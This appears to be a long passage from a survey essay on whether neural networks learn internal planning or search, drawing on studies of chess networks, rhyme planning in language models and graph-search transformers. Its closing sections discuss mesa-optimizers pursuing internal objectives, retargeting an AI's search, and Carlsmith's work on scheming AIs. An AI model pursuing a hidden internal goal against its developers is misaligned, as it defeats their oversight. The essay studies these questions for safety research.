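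Evaluation and selection are still partly separable under intervention. Without any retraining, ordinary code can apply the value output to the position after each legal move and choose the best move. Jenner and colleagues note that this plays better than the policy output alone. The tree search also combines the value output with a different selection procedure. Within a single pass, though, both outputs depend on the same body, so changing the body can affect the value of a position as well as the choice of move. Reading out the value at layer 12 on the forgotten puzzles would help test whether the late layers change only the selection. If the value showed a win that later disappeared, those layers would be changing the evaluation too.

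### Layers are not stages of training

Every row in the table of ratings comes from the same finished network, so the rise from a beginner at the input to a strong player at the output is not a learning curve. Gradient descent trained all the layers together, and the readout at layer 5 may play nothing like the whole network did early in training. Likewise, the late override doesn't show that the preference for safety developed after lookahead. The preference could have developed first and stayed in the last layers while lookahead developed in earlier ones.

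The depth of a calculation can change while the weights stay fixed. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied an eight-layer network that imitates human players and takes their rating as an input. Litman ablated each attention head in turn and averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighting each head by its effect. For moves that attack the king and queen at once, raising the rating from 700 to 2500 shifted this average 0.5 to 0.9 layers deeper.

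Checkpoints can separate the two kinds of progress. Litman describes a 2022 study of AlphaZero, the program Leela is modelled on, that probed for chess concepts at every layer and at many points in training. The concept of having both bishops, for instance, was clearest in the middle to late layers and only very late in training. To test Leela's lookahead, researchers would have to cut the link from the third move at each checkpoint, just as they would have to ablate the pawn signal at each one. They should measure the loss as well as the choice of move, because the link could lower the loss before it changed any moves. If cutting the link had no effect until the network could compare two lines, the irreducibility argument would gain some support.

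Leela's usual training would complicate such a study because the searches that supply the targets improve along with the network. A new ability at one checkpoint might reflect better targets rather than an earlier part becoming useful. *Chessformer* avoids this problem by training its networks on a fixed set of games, played by an earlier Leela network after its strength had levelled off, so the targets stay the same throughout training.

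## Partial planning in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its basic training scores only its predictions of the next token, so it does not directly reward planning. Even so, some models represent a later word in their activations, without any written reasoning, and then write words that lead up to it.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, its activations already represented "rabbit" and a second candidate, "habit". This suggests that the model planned the rhyme in advance instead of improvising the line and looking for a rhyme only when it reached the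 last word.

When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The intervention changed the middle of the line as well as its end, since "like a starving" leads naturally to "rabbit" and "a powerful" does not. When they injected an unrelated word, such as "green", the model often ended its line with that word.

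*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that this evidence comes from a few persuasive examples in one closed model. According to the summary in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), injected words appeared in 70% of 25 poems, and Lindsey's group found representations of planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

### Forward and backward planning

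In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it does both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it.

Suppose a model that has read "The capital of Texas" already represents "Austin". If deleting that representation prevents the model from writing "Austin" later, the model was planning forward. But it probably wasn't planning backward, because the next word, "is", would be the same for any capital.

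This definition is stricter than asking whether a probe can predict later words. A probe could predict far ahead in a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although that task needs no plan. Hanna and Ameisen retested an earlier claim about stories in which models had to introduce a new animal in the next sentence. In Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tried, fewer than 10% of the stories switched to the other animal.

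### Why an accountant needs "an"

The main test uses descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which naturally ends with "an accountant". To write "an" instead of "a", the model needs information about the noun that follows. The test therefore requires backward planning, but over only one word. Of the 458 descriptions, 105 call for "an".

Researchers traced the calculation with transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate a model's feedforward steps using many more units, few of which are active at once. Each unit, or feature, ideally responds to one concept, so researchers can label it and change it separately. In Qwen-3 14B, features for accounting become active at the word "is". They activate features that promote "accountant", which then activate features that promote "an".

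| Qwen-3 model | Writes "an" when needed | Features for the planned noun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Never | Very few |
| 4B and 8B | Some of the time | Many in successes, clearly fewer in failures |
| 14B | Over 80% of the time | Many in both |

When Hanna and Ameisen set the features to zero in cases a model had got right, "an" became less likely. Multiplying the features by five in cases a model had got wrong made "an" much more likely, including in the 4B and 8B models, while boosting randomly chosen features did not help. The 4B and 8B models therefore seem to have a working connection from noun to article, and to fail at least partly because they don't activate the noun strongly enough.

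The "accountant" features seem to promote "an" mostly through other features rather than directly. When the researchers boosted them while holding all other features fixed, most of the benefit disappeared. The model might instead treat "an accountant" as one long word. But the same mechanism appears in a second task, where the model has to write "there is 1 dog left" with "is" instead of "are", and the one-word explanation is less plausible there.

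The second task also shows that a model can predict what comes later without planning backward from it. Small models write "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb. The information about the number is available to them, but it doesn't affect their choice of verb.

This counts against premise 2 of the irreducibility argument, that each part is useless without the others. During basic training the text supplies the correct article, so a model that represents "accountant" predicts the noun better even if it had expected "a". Representing the noun therefore lowers the loss on its own, as in the version of the abc model where one part has a separate term in the loss. The link from noun to article can then become useful gradually, because a weak link can lower the loss before it changes the model's choice, as with lookahead in Leela's network. However, the 4B model is not an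 early stage of the 14B model, so comparing them cannot show that training followed this route.

### Couplets with little preparation

A couplet requires a plan that spans a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines and found that Qwen-3 14B completed about 60% of them with an exact rhyme. However, the model usually does something close to improvising, writing most of the second line without much use of the rhyme. Near the end, features that mark the end of a line of poetry become active and direct attention back to the last word of the first line. This attention retrieves the sound to match, such as "-ayed", and the model writes a word with that sound.

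To test for planning, the researchers intervened at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for the original rhyme and boosting those for another. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. If the models also planned backward, the earlier words in the new second line should prepare for the new rhyme. To check this, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the new second lines, then had the models complete each while still steering them towards the new rhyme. The models produced it about equally often in both cases, so the changed words had not made the new rhyme more likely.

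The models showed some signs of planning over shorter distances. In a minority of couplets, the 14B model had features for a particular word, such as "night", before it wrote "in the night". Boosting such features in children's stories sometimes produced a suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of the steered outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the words before it.

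Hanna and Ameisen conclude that language models learn to plan piece by piece. Forward planning improves before backward planning, and a model may plan in one task but not in another, depending on the model's size and on how common and complex the task is. In the circuits, features for a planned word often activate features for what should precede it, but the model has to learn these connections separately for each kind of preparation, such as choosing "an" before "accountant" or writing a whole phrase that leads to a rhyme. Results in Spanish fit this account, since the models choose between "el" and "la" less reliably than between "a" and "an" and have few features for the planned noun.

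### Steering 23 models

Maar and colleagues find more backward planning. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a simpler method that doesn't require transcoders. They steered each model at a single token, using the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with another. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all the models, though less reliably in some of the weakest.

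To measure preparation, they took each second line out of its couplet, removed its last word and asked the model to complete it. With no first line to rhyme with, only the words of the second line could favour one ending over another. For example, "And stood for years, enduring every" might still lead to "trick". Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, and steered lines favoured the new rhyme to a similar degree.

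The two studies used different tests, which may explain much of their disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering towards the new rhyme during the test, and this may have hidden a small contribution from the rest of the line. Maar and colleagues removed every other source of the rhyme, so their test can detect weaker preparation.

Their results on articles also look more positive. When they steered the answer to a question from "elephant" towards "whale", all 23 models wrote "an" less often and "a" more often. However, they measured a shift in frequency, whereas Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a model gets the rarer article right. Maar and colleagues also kept only questions that were easy for small models. A steering direction contains every average difference between the two sets of questions, which may include a direct preference for one article. The shift alone therefore does not prove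 that the noun determined the article.

Both studies nevertheless find different circuits for different tasks. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the effect of rhyme steering on four couplets to two attention heads, which contributed little when the model answered questions. Jacopin reports that in small models, the heads that recur in rhyming do not overlap with those most important for recalling facts.

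### The move to the line break

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined where in the text a model keeps information about a coming rhyme. They distinguished places where a probe can read the rhyme from a "planning site", where changing the information also changes the rhyme. In couplets, probes at the line break could often identify a rhyme about eight tokens away, but in ordinary text, probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) also found a short planning horizon in models' written reasoning, except in tasks with a regular structure.

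To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui took pairs of first lines that differed in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activations at one token from one run into the other and counted how often the second line switched to the other rhyme.

| Model | New rhyme after swapping the last word | New rhyme after swapping the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
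| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

The last word affects the rhyme in nearly all of the models, but that doesn't require a plan, since a model that improvises and then looks back for a rhyme would give the same result. Only Gemma-3 27B makes much use of the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did. In Gemma's early layers, the rhyme depends on the activations at the last word. Around layer 30 of 62, their influence falls and the rhyme depends mainly on the activations at the line break.

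Five attention heads transfer most of the rhyme information. Swapping the outputs of the top one, two or three had almost no effect, while swapping all five in a test of this specific path produced the new rhyme 57% of the time. This doesn't show that a single head was useless while the mechanism was developing, although the result resembles a mechanism whose parts are useless separately. The test used a fully trained network, in which the unchanged heads still deliver the old rhyme and may outweigh the swapped ones.

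### How growth can be both gradual and abrupt

Ma and Rui treat the formation of a planning site as a distinct step that only certain models show, while Hanna and Ameisen describe abilities that grow with size. The results are compatible, partly because they come from different measurements. The influence of the last word rises steadily with size in the Qwen3 models, whereas the influence of the line break in the Gemma-3 models is absent up to 12B and strong at 27B. The information that probes can read at the line break grows much more smoothly, and its advantage over the next token rises from 0.11 in Gemma-3 1B to 0.38 in the 27B model.

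A gradual change inside a network can also produce an abrupt change in its output if two signals compete. Suppose the last word supplies a signal of strength 5, the line break supplies one of strength n, and the line break's signal determines the rhyme with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2(n − 5))). For n = 3, 4, 5 and 6, the probability is 0.02, 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88. Nobody has shown that Gemma works this way, but a jump in behaviour need not mean that a mechanism appeared all at once.

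Size alone doesn't explain the jump between the 12B and 27B Gemma-3 models. Maar and colleagues could steer Gemma2 9B at the line break, but Ma and Rui found almost no effect there in a 70B Llama model, so architecture or training data must also matter. How sharp the jump is remains uncertain, because the study used only five pairs of first lines and included no Gemma-3 model between those two sizes.

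### Targets without a clear comparison

These circuits perform some of the roles in planning. A feature for "accountant" represents a likely future word, so it predicts, and it influences the choice of article, so it contributes to selection. This is shallow lookahead. Evaluation is harder to identify. A model trained to predict text doesn't need to represent whether "accountant" is a desirable outcome, only how likely it is. The strength of the feature could represent that likelihood, which would entangle prediction and evaluation in one number.

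The couplet example shows two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", active at once, as two routes can be in the Sokoban network. Explicit search would require something like working out a line for each candidate and comparing the lines, and the example does not show that the model does this.

The closest evidence of competition comes from computer code. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) studied Gemma-2-2B on short programming problems. It counted a feature as planning if the feature promoted a later token, and if suppressing the feature removed that token and changed both the next token and something in between. In one problem, the model has to sort pairs by their second element, which it does with an instruction that ends in the index 1. A feature for "1" is active before the model writes the comma that introduces this instruction.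 When the feature is suppressed, the model closes the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program fails its test.

The researchers could classify 24 of 60 problems, finding planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. One of the 13 asks for the nth tetrahedral number, which is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The instruction-tuned model had features for the "2" in this formula. The base model had them too, but it also had features for a minus sign, which belongs to the wrong formula 1 + 2(n − 1), and it wrote that formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the base model wrote the correct formula.

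So there were two competing targets, and the model followed the wrong one. The experiment doesn't show whether the model had assessed the formulas or had only learned two associations, one stronger than the other. The same model improvised the carrot couplet, ending it with "a crunchy habit", and Nainani and colleagues found no rule for when it plans.

### Training when only a complete plan counts

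Comparing finished models reveals little about how planning develops. Nainani and colleagues found that the base model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems, and often had planning features when it failed. They conclude that instruction tuning refines planning instead of creating it. Their sample is small, and they had selected problems that the tuned model solved. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning could increase the pressure to plan, because a model that continues from its own text must continue from any wrong "a" it writes. Neither study tests that suggestion or follows planning features across training checkpoints.

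*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) gives training curves for a simpler task, in which models are trained to find a route in a star-shaped graph. Suppose the branches from the centre are a–b–c, d–e–f and g–h–i, and the target is f. The model has to name the first step, d, without writing anything else. All the branches look alike, so it has to trace the links back from f to e to d. A model that gets only as far as e does no better than guessing.

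The small transformers that Xu and colleagues trained from scratch learned in two stages. They first learned to name any neighbour of the graph's centre, which is correct one time in three. Then they either learned the full method and answered perfectly, or memorized the training graphs and stayed at chance on new ones. They succeeded with branches of length 3 but not 4, and extra layers did not help. Much larger models, which the researchers trained further on the task, handled branches of length 5 at most. GPT-5.4, which they could only prompt with examples, reached length 7 with its written reasoning switched off.

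The irreducibility argument is strongest for tasks like this one, where a partial plan is no better than none. But the failures don't show that the models couldn't carry out longer plans. Models trained only on length 5 solved some graphs of up to length 8, although models trained directly on lengths 6, 7 and 8 never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues also cite work by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long problems learned to look at least 15 steps ahead. A longer plan repeats the same backward step, so a model that has learned the step on short problems has most of what it needs for long ones.

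## Whether blended planning can grow into general search

The planners described so far are narrow. The Sokoban network plans only in Sokoban, Leela's network looks ahead only in chess, and language models use different circuits to prepare an article and a rhyme. A defender of the irreducibility argument can accept all of them and apply the argument to general search instead. On this view, blends of lookahead and evaluation are easy to reach because each task rewards its own small pieces of planning. General search is a single procedure that accepts goals from many domains and returns a plan for each. It needs somewhere to put the goal, a world model that covers more than one domain, and a search routine that connects the two. None of these parts improves on the narrow planners until the others work.

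The local planners could even get in the way, because they have already removed most of the error that general search might have reduced. A small change to the abc model gives an idea of the size of this effect. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts of general search, and let local planners already supply a share h of success, so the loss is

L = ½(1 − h − abc)².

The push on c is now ab(1 − h − abc). If h is 0.9, the push on weak parts is a tenth of what it would be without local planners. Three parts that start at 0.01 then take roughly 1,000 units of time to halve the remaining error, instead of about 100.

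In the same model, general search can still develop if local planning has already produced a world model and an evaluator that general search can use at half strength. With a and b fixed at 0.5, c halves the remaining error in about 11 units. Reusable parts matter much more here than the weaker incentive. The dispute therefore depends on whether the parts of local planners are reusable and whether training includes enough problems that local planners can't solve.

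### Diverse tasks and short descriptions

Hubinger and colleagues give two main reasons why training might favour search. One is the diversity of tasks. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. It has to divide the bits it spends on heuristics among all N situations, but a learned search process runs afresh in each one. If a process that contributes x bits per situation costs f(x) bits to build, the best choice of x maximizes

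(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search uses up 50 of it, so training can produce at most 20 bits of search. With 10 situations, heuristics alone contribute 100 bits to each, far more than search could. With 100 situations, heuristics contribute only 10 bits to each, while search still contributes 20. The two contribute equally at 50 situations, and search contributes more beyond that.

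This calculation identifies the best way to allocate the bits but doesn't show whether a gradual process could reach it. Suppose the first 200 bits used for search achieve nothing because the parts don't work yet. With 100 situations, using every bit for search is still best, giving 16 bits per situation against 10 with no search. But after the first 200 bits, the total per situation has fallen to 8, so a process that accepts only improvements would never start. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem "reachability" and note that a large portion of an optimization algorithm might have to be present before performance improves at all. This is a milder form of premise 2.

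Their other reason is compression. A routine that solves any maze is shorter than a list of every turn through one long maze. Training that favours short descriptions might therefore produce a general maze solver even from a single maze.

*What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022) adds that search is recursive. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner can first look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento. It can solve this smaller problem by calling itself if it accepts any start and destination, but not if Seattle is built in. This answers part of the narrowness objection well, because a replaceable goal can be useful even within a single task.

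A general routine would still be of little use if each goal needed its own heuristics. Wentworth argues that a planner can generate heuristics by relaxing a problem, which means ignoring some of its constraints. For example, a planner that ignores the walls of a maze can use the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide to which direction to try first. He also argues that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. Someone short of time does well to start with the calendar, whether she is planning a shopping trip or a holiday.

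*Agency As a Natural Abstraction* applies the diversity argument to a network that has to play 1,000 games with different rules. Separate heuristics for each game would use a lot of memory and wouldn't help with the 1,001st. A general optimizer would avoid both problems, and the post concludes that any sufficiently powerful AI will be a mesa-optimizer. But the argument leaves out designs between the two extremes, such as heuristics that several games share. It also compares finished systems, so it doesn't address the dip in the example with 200 wasted bits.

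### What search costs inside a network

In the comments on *What's General-Purpose Search*, Ivan Vendrov, who had argued in his own post that gradient descent doesn't favour internal search, disputes the compression argument. He thinks gradient descent with weight decay favours small weights rather than short programs. Weight decay commonly penalizes the sum of the squared weights, so one weight of 10 adds 100 to the sum while ten weights of 1 add only 10, even though the single weight is easier to describe. A short program can also take a very long time to run, whereas a feedforward network has a fixed number of layers. Any computation it uses for search is unavailable for better heuristics.

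Vendrov also points out that if training strongly favoured compact solutions, researchers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100. In his experience, they could shrink such models only by a factor of about 2 before performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replies that freedom to vary half the directions in weight space would already be a lot. He adds that each of those directions might involve many weights, so researchers couldn't exploit them by deleting weights one at a time.

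A commenter on Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* argues that a model that can do 10^15 operations can't consider 10^100 plans. It might consider ten, or a million, but then most of the work is generating good candidates. Wentworth replied that this treats search as guess-and-check. A*, for example, uses a heuristic to decide which partial routes to extend, so it avoids examining most of the possibilities.

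Vendrov accepted that general methods for generating heuristics are a strong reason to expect search algorithms like A* inside trained networks. He accepted the point about recursion only for recurrent networks, which can reuse a routine. Hubinger and colleagues likewise expect a penalty on running time to make mesa-optimizers less likely, and memory that persists between steps to make them more likely.

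The compute argument is good evidence against brute-force search in a single pass, but weaker evidence against search with good heuristics. It is also weaker when a language model writes out its reasoning, because the model then applies the same weights again for every token.

### Transformers that learned to search graphs

Mazes and road maps are graphs, meaning points joined by links. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on graphs with one-way links. Given a graph, a start and a goal, the network had to output the next point on a route to the goal. The goal changed from one input to the next, so the network needed a procedure that worked for many goals.

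The training graphs made a large difference. Most random graphs need only one or two steps of lookahead, and a network trained on them did poorly even at depth five. The researchers then included every depth equally often and removed cues that made shortcuts work. A six-layer network trained this way solved nearly all the test problems, whichever of three methods had generated the graphs. Another network, trained on depths up to 12, could also handle depths 13 and 14 but nothing deeper.

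Saparov and colleagues traced which attention links affected the answer and found that the network keeps a set of reachable points for every point in the graph and merges these sets layer by layer. Suppose the graph has links from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 5. One layer can compute that 3 is reachable from 1 and that 5 is reachable from 3. The next can combine these results to find that 5 is reachable from 1. The distance covered can double with each layer, though in practice the networks often merged smaller sets than they could have. A single merge solves some short problems, so training can probably progress gradually from these to longer ones.

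So a feedforward network can learn a search procedure with a replaceable goal, though the procedure is general only across graphs, not across subjects. It became harder to learn as the graphs grew. With the network's size fixed, fewer and fewer of 14 training runs succeeded, and larger networks didn't reliably need less training on graphs of up to 31 points. Writing out intermediate steps made the task easier to learn, but larger graphs remained difficult.

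Saparov and colleagues conclude that scale and standard training will not give transformers a robust ability to search. That conclusion is a long extrapolation from tiny networks, most of which had a hidden dimension of only 16. They acknowledge that much larger models, a curriculum of easier problems, or networks that reuse their layers might do better.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, identify one way hard problems can prevent a network from learning the general method. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell which points are connected in graphs up to 3^L steps across (9 steps for two layers, 27 for three). Training graphs within this limit push the network towards an exact algorithm, while larger ones push it towards a heuristic based on how many links each point has. When the researchers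 removed the larger graphs from training, both simplified and standard transformers learned the exact algorithm. Diverse training problems therefore favour a general procedure only if the network has enough layers to carry it out.

Good performance on varied graphs doesn't always require search, either. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids but poor generalization on graphs made of disconnected chains. It suggests that networks succeed on grids because they can place the points on a simple internal map and infer from their positions which ones are connected.

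### Skills stored in separate copies

A graph-searching network could reuse its procedure on every problem because the problems had the same form. For general search to grow out of local planners, planners for different subjects would have to share mechanisms too. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that ordinary training tends to prevent this by splitting one piece of knowledge into several disconnected copies (they call this splitting "fracture") and mixing these with unrelated abilities.

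Researchers compared two networks that draw the same skull by turning each pixel's coordinates into a colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones would reproduce, without a set target. The researchers trained the second by gradient descent to copy the first one's picture. The bred network represents the skull's symmetry early on, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network builds the two sides separately until its last layer, and changing a weight distorts the picture.

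If planning skills fracture in this way, a network could contain many local planners, each with its own copy of "look one step ahead". Improving one copy wouldn't improve the others, and general search would have few shared parts to build on. Csordás and colleagues found a small example of this duplication in networks that learned addition twice. Kumar and colleagues give another from GPT-3, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals in all three.

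The skull example is weaker evidence about planning than about pictures. The copying network was trained on every pixel it would ever have to draw, so there were no new cases where discovering the symmetry would have helped. The graph-searching networks constantly faced new graphs, and they did learn a shared procedure. The bred network also developed differently, because its structure grew along with its weights while people selected promising pictures. Kumar and colleagues expect fracture from any method that pursues a single fixed objective, but they don't think gradient descent always causes it. They note that its visible signs become rarer in larger language models, although it might persist inside them.

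### Entangled first, separated later

Planning could begin entangled and separate later if something in training rewarded the separation. Biologists have studied two forces that might do this in evolution. One is pressure to limit connections. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved small networks to detect whether eight pixels showed one object on the left and another on the right. They selected some populations for performance alone and others for both performance and few, short connections.

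| Result | Performance alone | With connection costs |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score after 25,000 generations | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "left and right" to "left or right" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "left or right" to "left and right" | 222.5 | 12 |

The score measures how many more connections fall within clusters than would by chance. In one illustrated run, the networks started with poorly separated modules and became more modular over the generations. Networks without modules could also solve the task perfectly, which helps explain why selecting for performance alone didn't produce separate modules. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues later found in simulations that connection costs also led to a hierarchy of modules, and that this hierarchy itself made adaptation faster (*The evolutionary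 origins of hierarchy*, 2015).

The other force is a changing goal. Clune and colleagues describe 2005 simulations by Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon in which networks evolved modules when the overall goal kept changing while its subproblems stayed the same, but not when the goal was constant. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reproduces the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly, and suggests why changing goals can speed up evolution. Informal attempts to repeat the effect in neural networks have had mixed success.

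A planner could benefit in the same way. Suppose a chess network has learned 50 tactical patterns, each with its own weight of −9 that combines the prediction of a recapture with the value of the queen. If the rules then change so that the queen is worth only 1, training has to correct all 50 weights, and each weight changes only when its pattern comes up. If the network instead has one shared number for the queen's value, training has to correct only that number. If each game's input includes the queen's value, a network that uses it doesn't need to change its weights.

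Ordinary training of a single chess network applies neither force strongly. The network's goal never changes, and weight decay penalizes large weights but doesn't limit the number of connections. Training a language model on many tasks, each described in its input, is closer to the changing goals in these simulations. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that learning to predict people could be another route. Because people plan, a network may need some machinery for working out what a planner would do in order to predict them, and it could later use that machinery to plan for itself. This would be an example of Thornhill and Ussery's adoption from a different function.

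If separation happens, it could be quick. Wentworth expects that a system might gain general abilities rapidly once it acquires general search, especially if it has already learned many general heuristics. In the abc model, such a system lacks only one of the three parts. But no study described here has followed a network from entangled planning to general search.

### How the predictions have fared

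*Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted that networks would build planning from messy heuristics instead of repeating one clean procedure. The results so far support this for chess but not for graph search.

| Prediction | Evidence so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Small networks will not rediscover the standard algorithms for the knapsack problem | No direct test | Open |
| Maze-solving networks will not learn a clean, repeated procedure | Small transformers search graphs by merging routes in layer after layer | Probably wrong |
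| Chess networks will not learn one either | Leela's network combines some lookahead with strong heuristics | Right so far |
| A language model playing chess will not call on an internal optimizer | No direct test | Open |
| A language model will use different circuits for chess and Go | Different circuits for rhymes and articles, but no comparison of the games | Weak support |

The graph result counts against the maze prediction because a maze is a kind of graph and these transformers have no recurrence. Ye and colleagues describe their exact method as equivalent to a standard technique, computing powers of the matrix that records a graph's links. However, the researchers had to choose the training graphs carefully to get these results, and the post was mainly about networks trained under ordinary conditions.

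Ye and colleagues' result also gives some indirect support to the commenter who expected networks with enough layers to learn dynamic programming for the knapsack problem.

The Sokoban network would have been a more striking counterexample, since it repeats the same route-extending steps and backs out of dead ends, but the post exempts recurrent networks like this one. The exemption is reasonable, but it makes the post's view harder to refute and leaves out the designs in which clean search is most likely. The exemption may also cover language models that reason in writing, and the post treats step-by-step reasoning as a weak form of the planning that could eventually become dangerous.

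The post also predicted that planning would grow gradually, with no clear starting point, though behaviour might change suddenly. Most of the evidence from the Sokoban network and language models fits this. But because the post allows for both gradual and sudden change, neither would be strong evidence against it.

### Replacing the goal of a blended planner

Whether planning can be separated from the rest of a network matters for a proposal about AI safety. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth suggests finding an AI's search process and its internal concept for what its developers want, then connecting the two, which he calls "retarget the search". This would remove the mismatch between the training objective and the AI's internal objective, because the developers would set the internal one directly. They would still have to choose a safe goal. The plan assumes that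 the AI has a search process with a replaceable goal and that its concepts resemble human ones.

Commenters objected that even a recognizable search process may contain a lot of knowledge specific to its old goal. If someone gave Stockfish the goal of having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, its search routine would still run, but its estimates of which moves lead to a win would help little, and its table of solved endgames would be useless. Wentworth replied that general methods could generate new heuristics, and that much of a planner's knowledge about its environment would be useful for any goal. His critic expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training tasks.

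Another commenter asked what there would be to retarget in a system that keeps setting itself new subgoals. Wentworth answered that developers should replace only the goal of the "outermost call", the search that starts all the others. The system could then keep choosing subgoals to serve the new goal. He thinks this would work even on a human brain, although the result would be very different from a normal person. He says most people act mainly on stored habits and rarely use their capacity for search.

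A blended planner may have no outermost call. An experimenter can give the graph-searching transformers a new destination by changing the input, but this doesn't change what counts as a good route. The Sokoban network prefers short routes but doesn't store that preference in a form that can be overwritten, so changing it would probably require retraining.

Wentworth suggests that a system without a replaceable search process might not be very dangerous, because dangerous intelligence may require one. Nobody has established that it does. A collection of local planners could cover enough of the world to carry out long and harmful plans without sharing a search routine.

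### Predicting a system with messy goals

In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness. A clean system has a distinct goal and general machinery for achieving it. A messy system's goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics and partial planners, and its goals are not sharply separate from its abilities. The Sokoban network is messy in this sense. People probably are too, and they still carry out plans that take years.

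Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer in unfamiliar circumstances to keep pursuing its internal objective, since it computes its actions directly from that objective. An observer who knows the objective of such a clean system could then predict which outcome it will work towards without knowing how it will get there.

In familiar conditions, an observer can similarly predict a messy system's behavior from its goal. For example, "it will push the boxes onto the targets by a short route" is a good forecast for the Sokoban network on ordinary levels. The forecast fails on much larger boards and when a longer route gets a head start. In both cases, an observer can predict what happens better from the mechanism than from the goal.

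Researchers can also measure some tendencies of a messy system that has no single stored goal. Sandmann and colleagues measured the preference for safe play in Leela's network as an average over thousands of positions. But such an average may not hold for positions unlike those sampled. To predict how a messy planner would act in an unfamiliar situation, developers would have to test it in similar ones, or trace its mechanism far enough to see which heuristics would determine its behavior.
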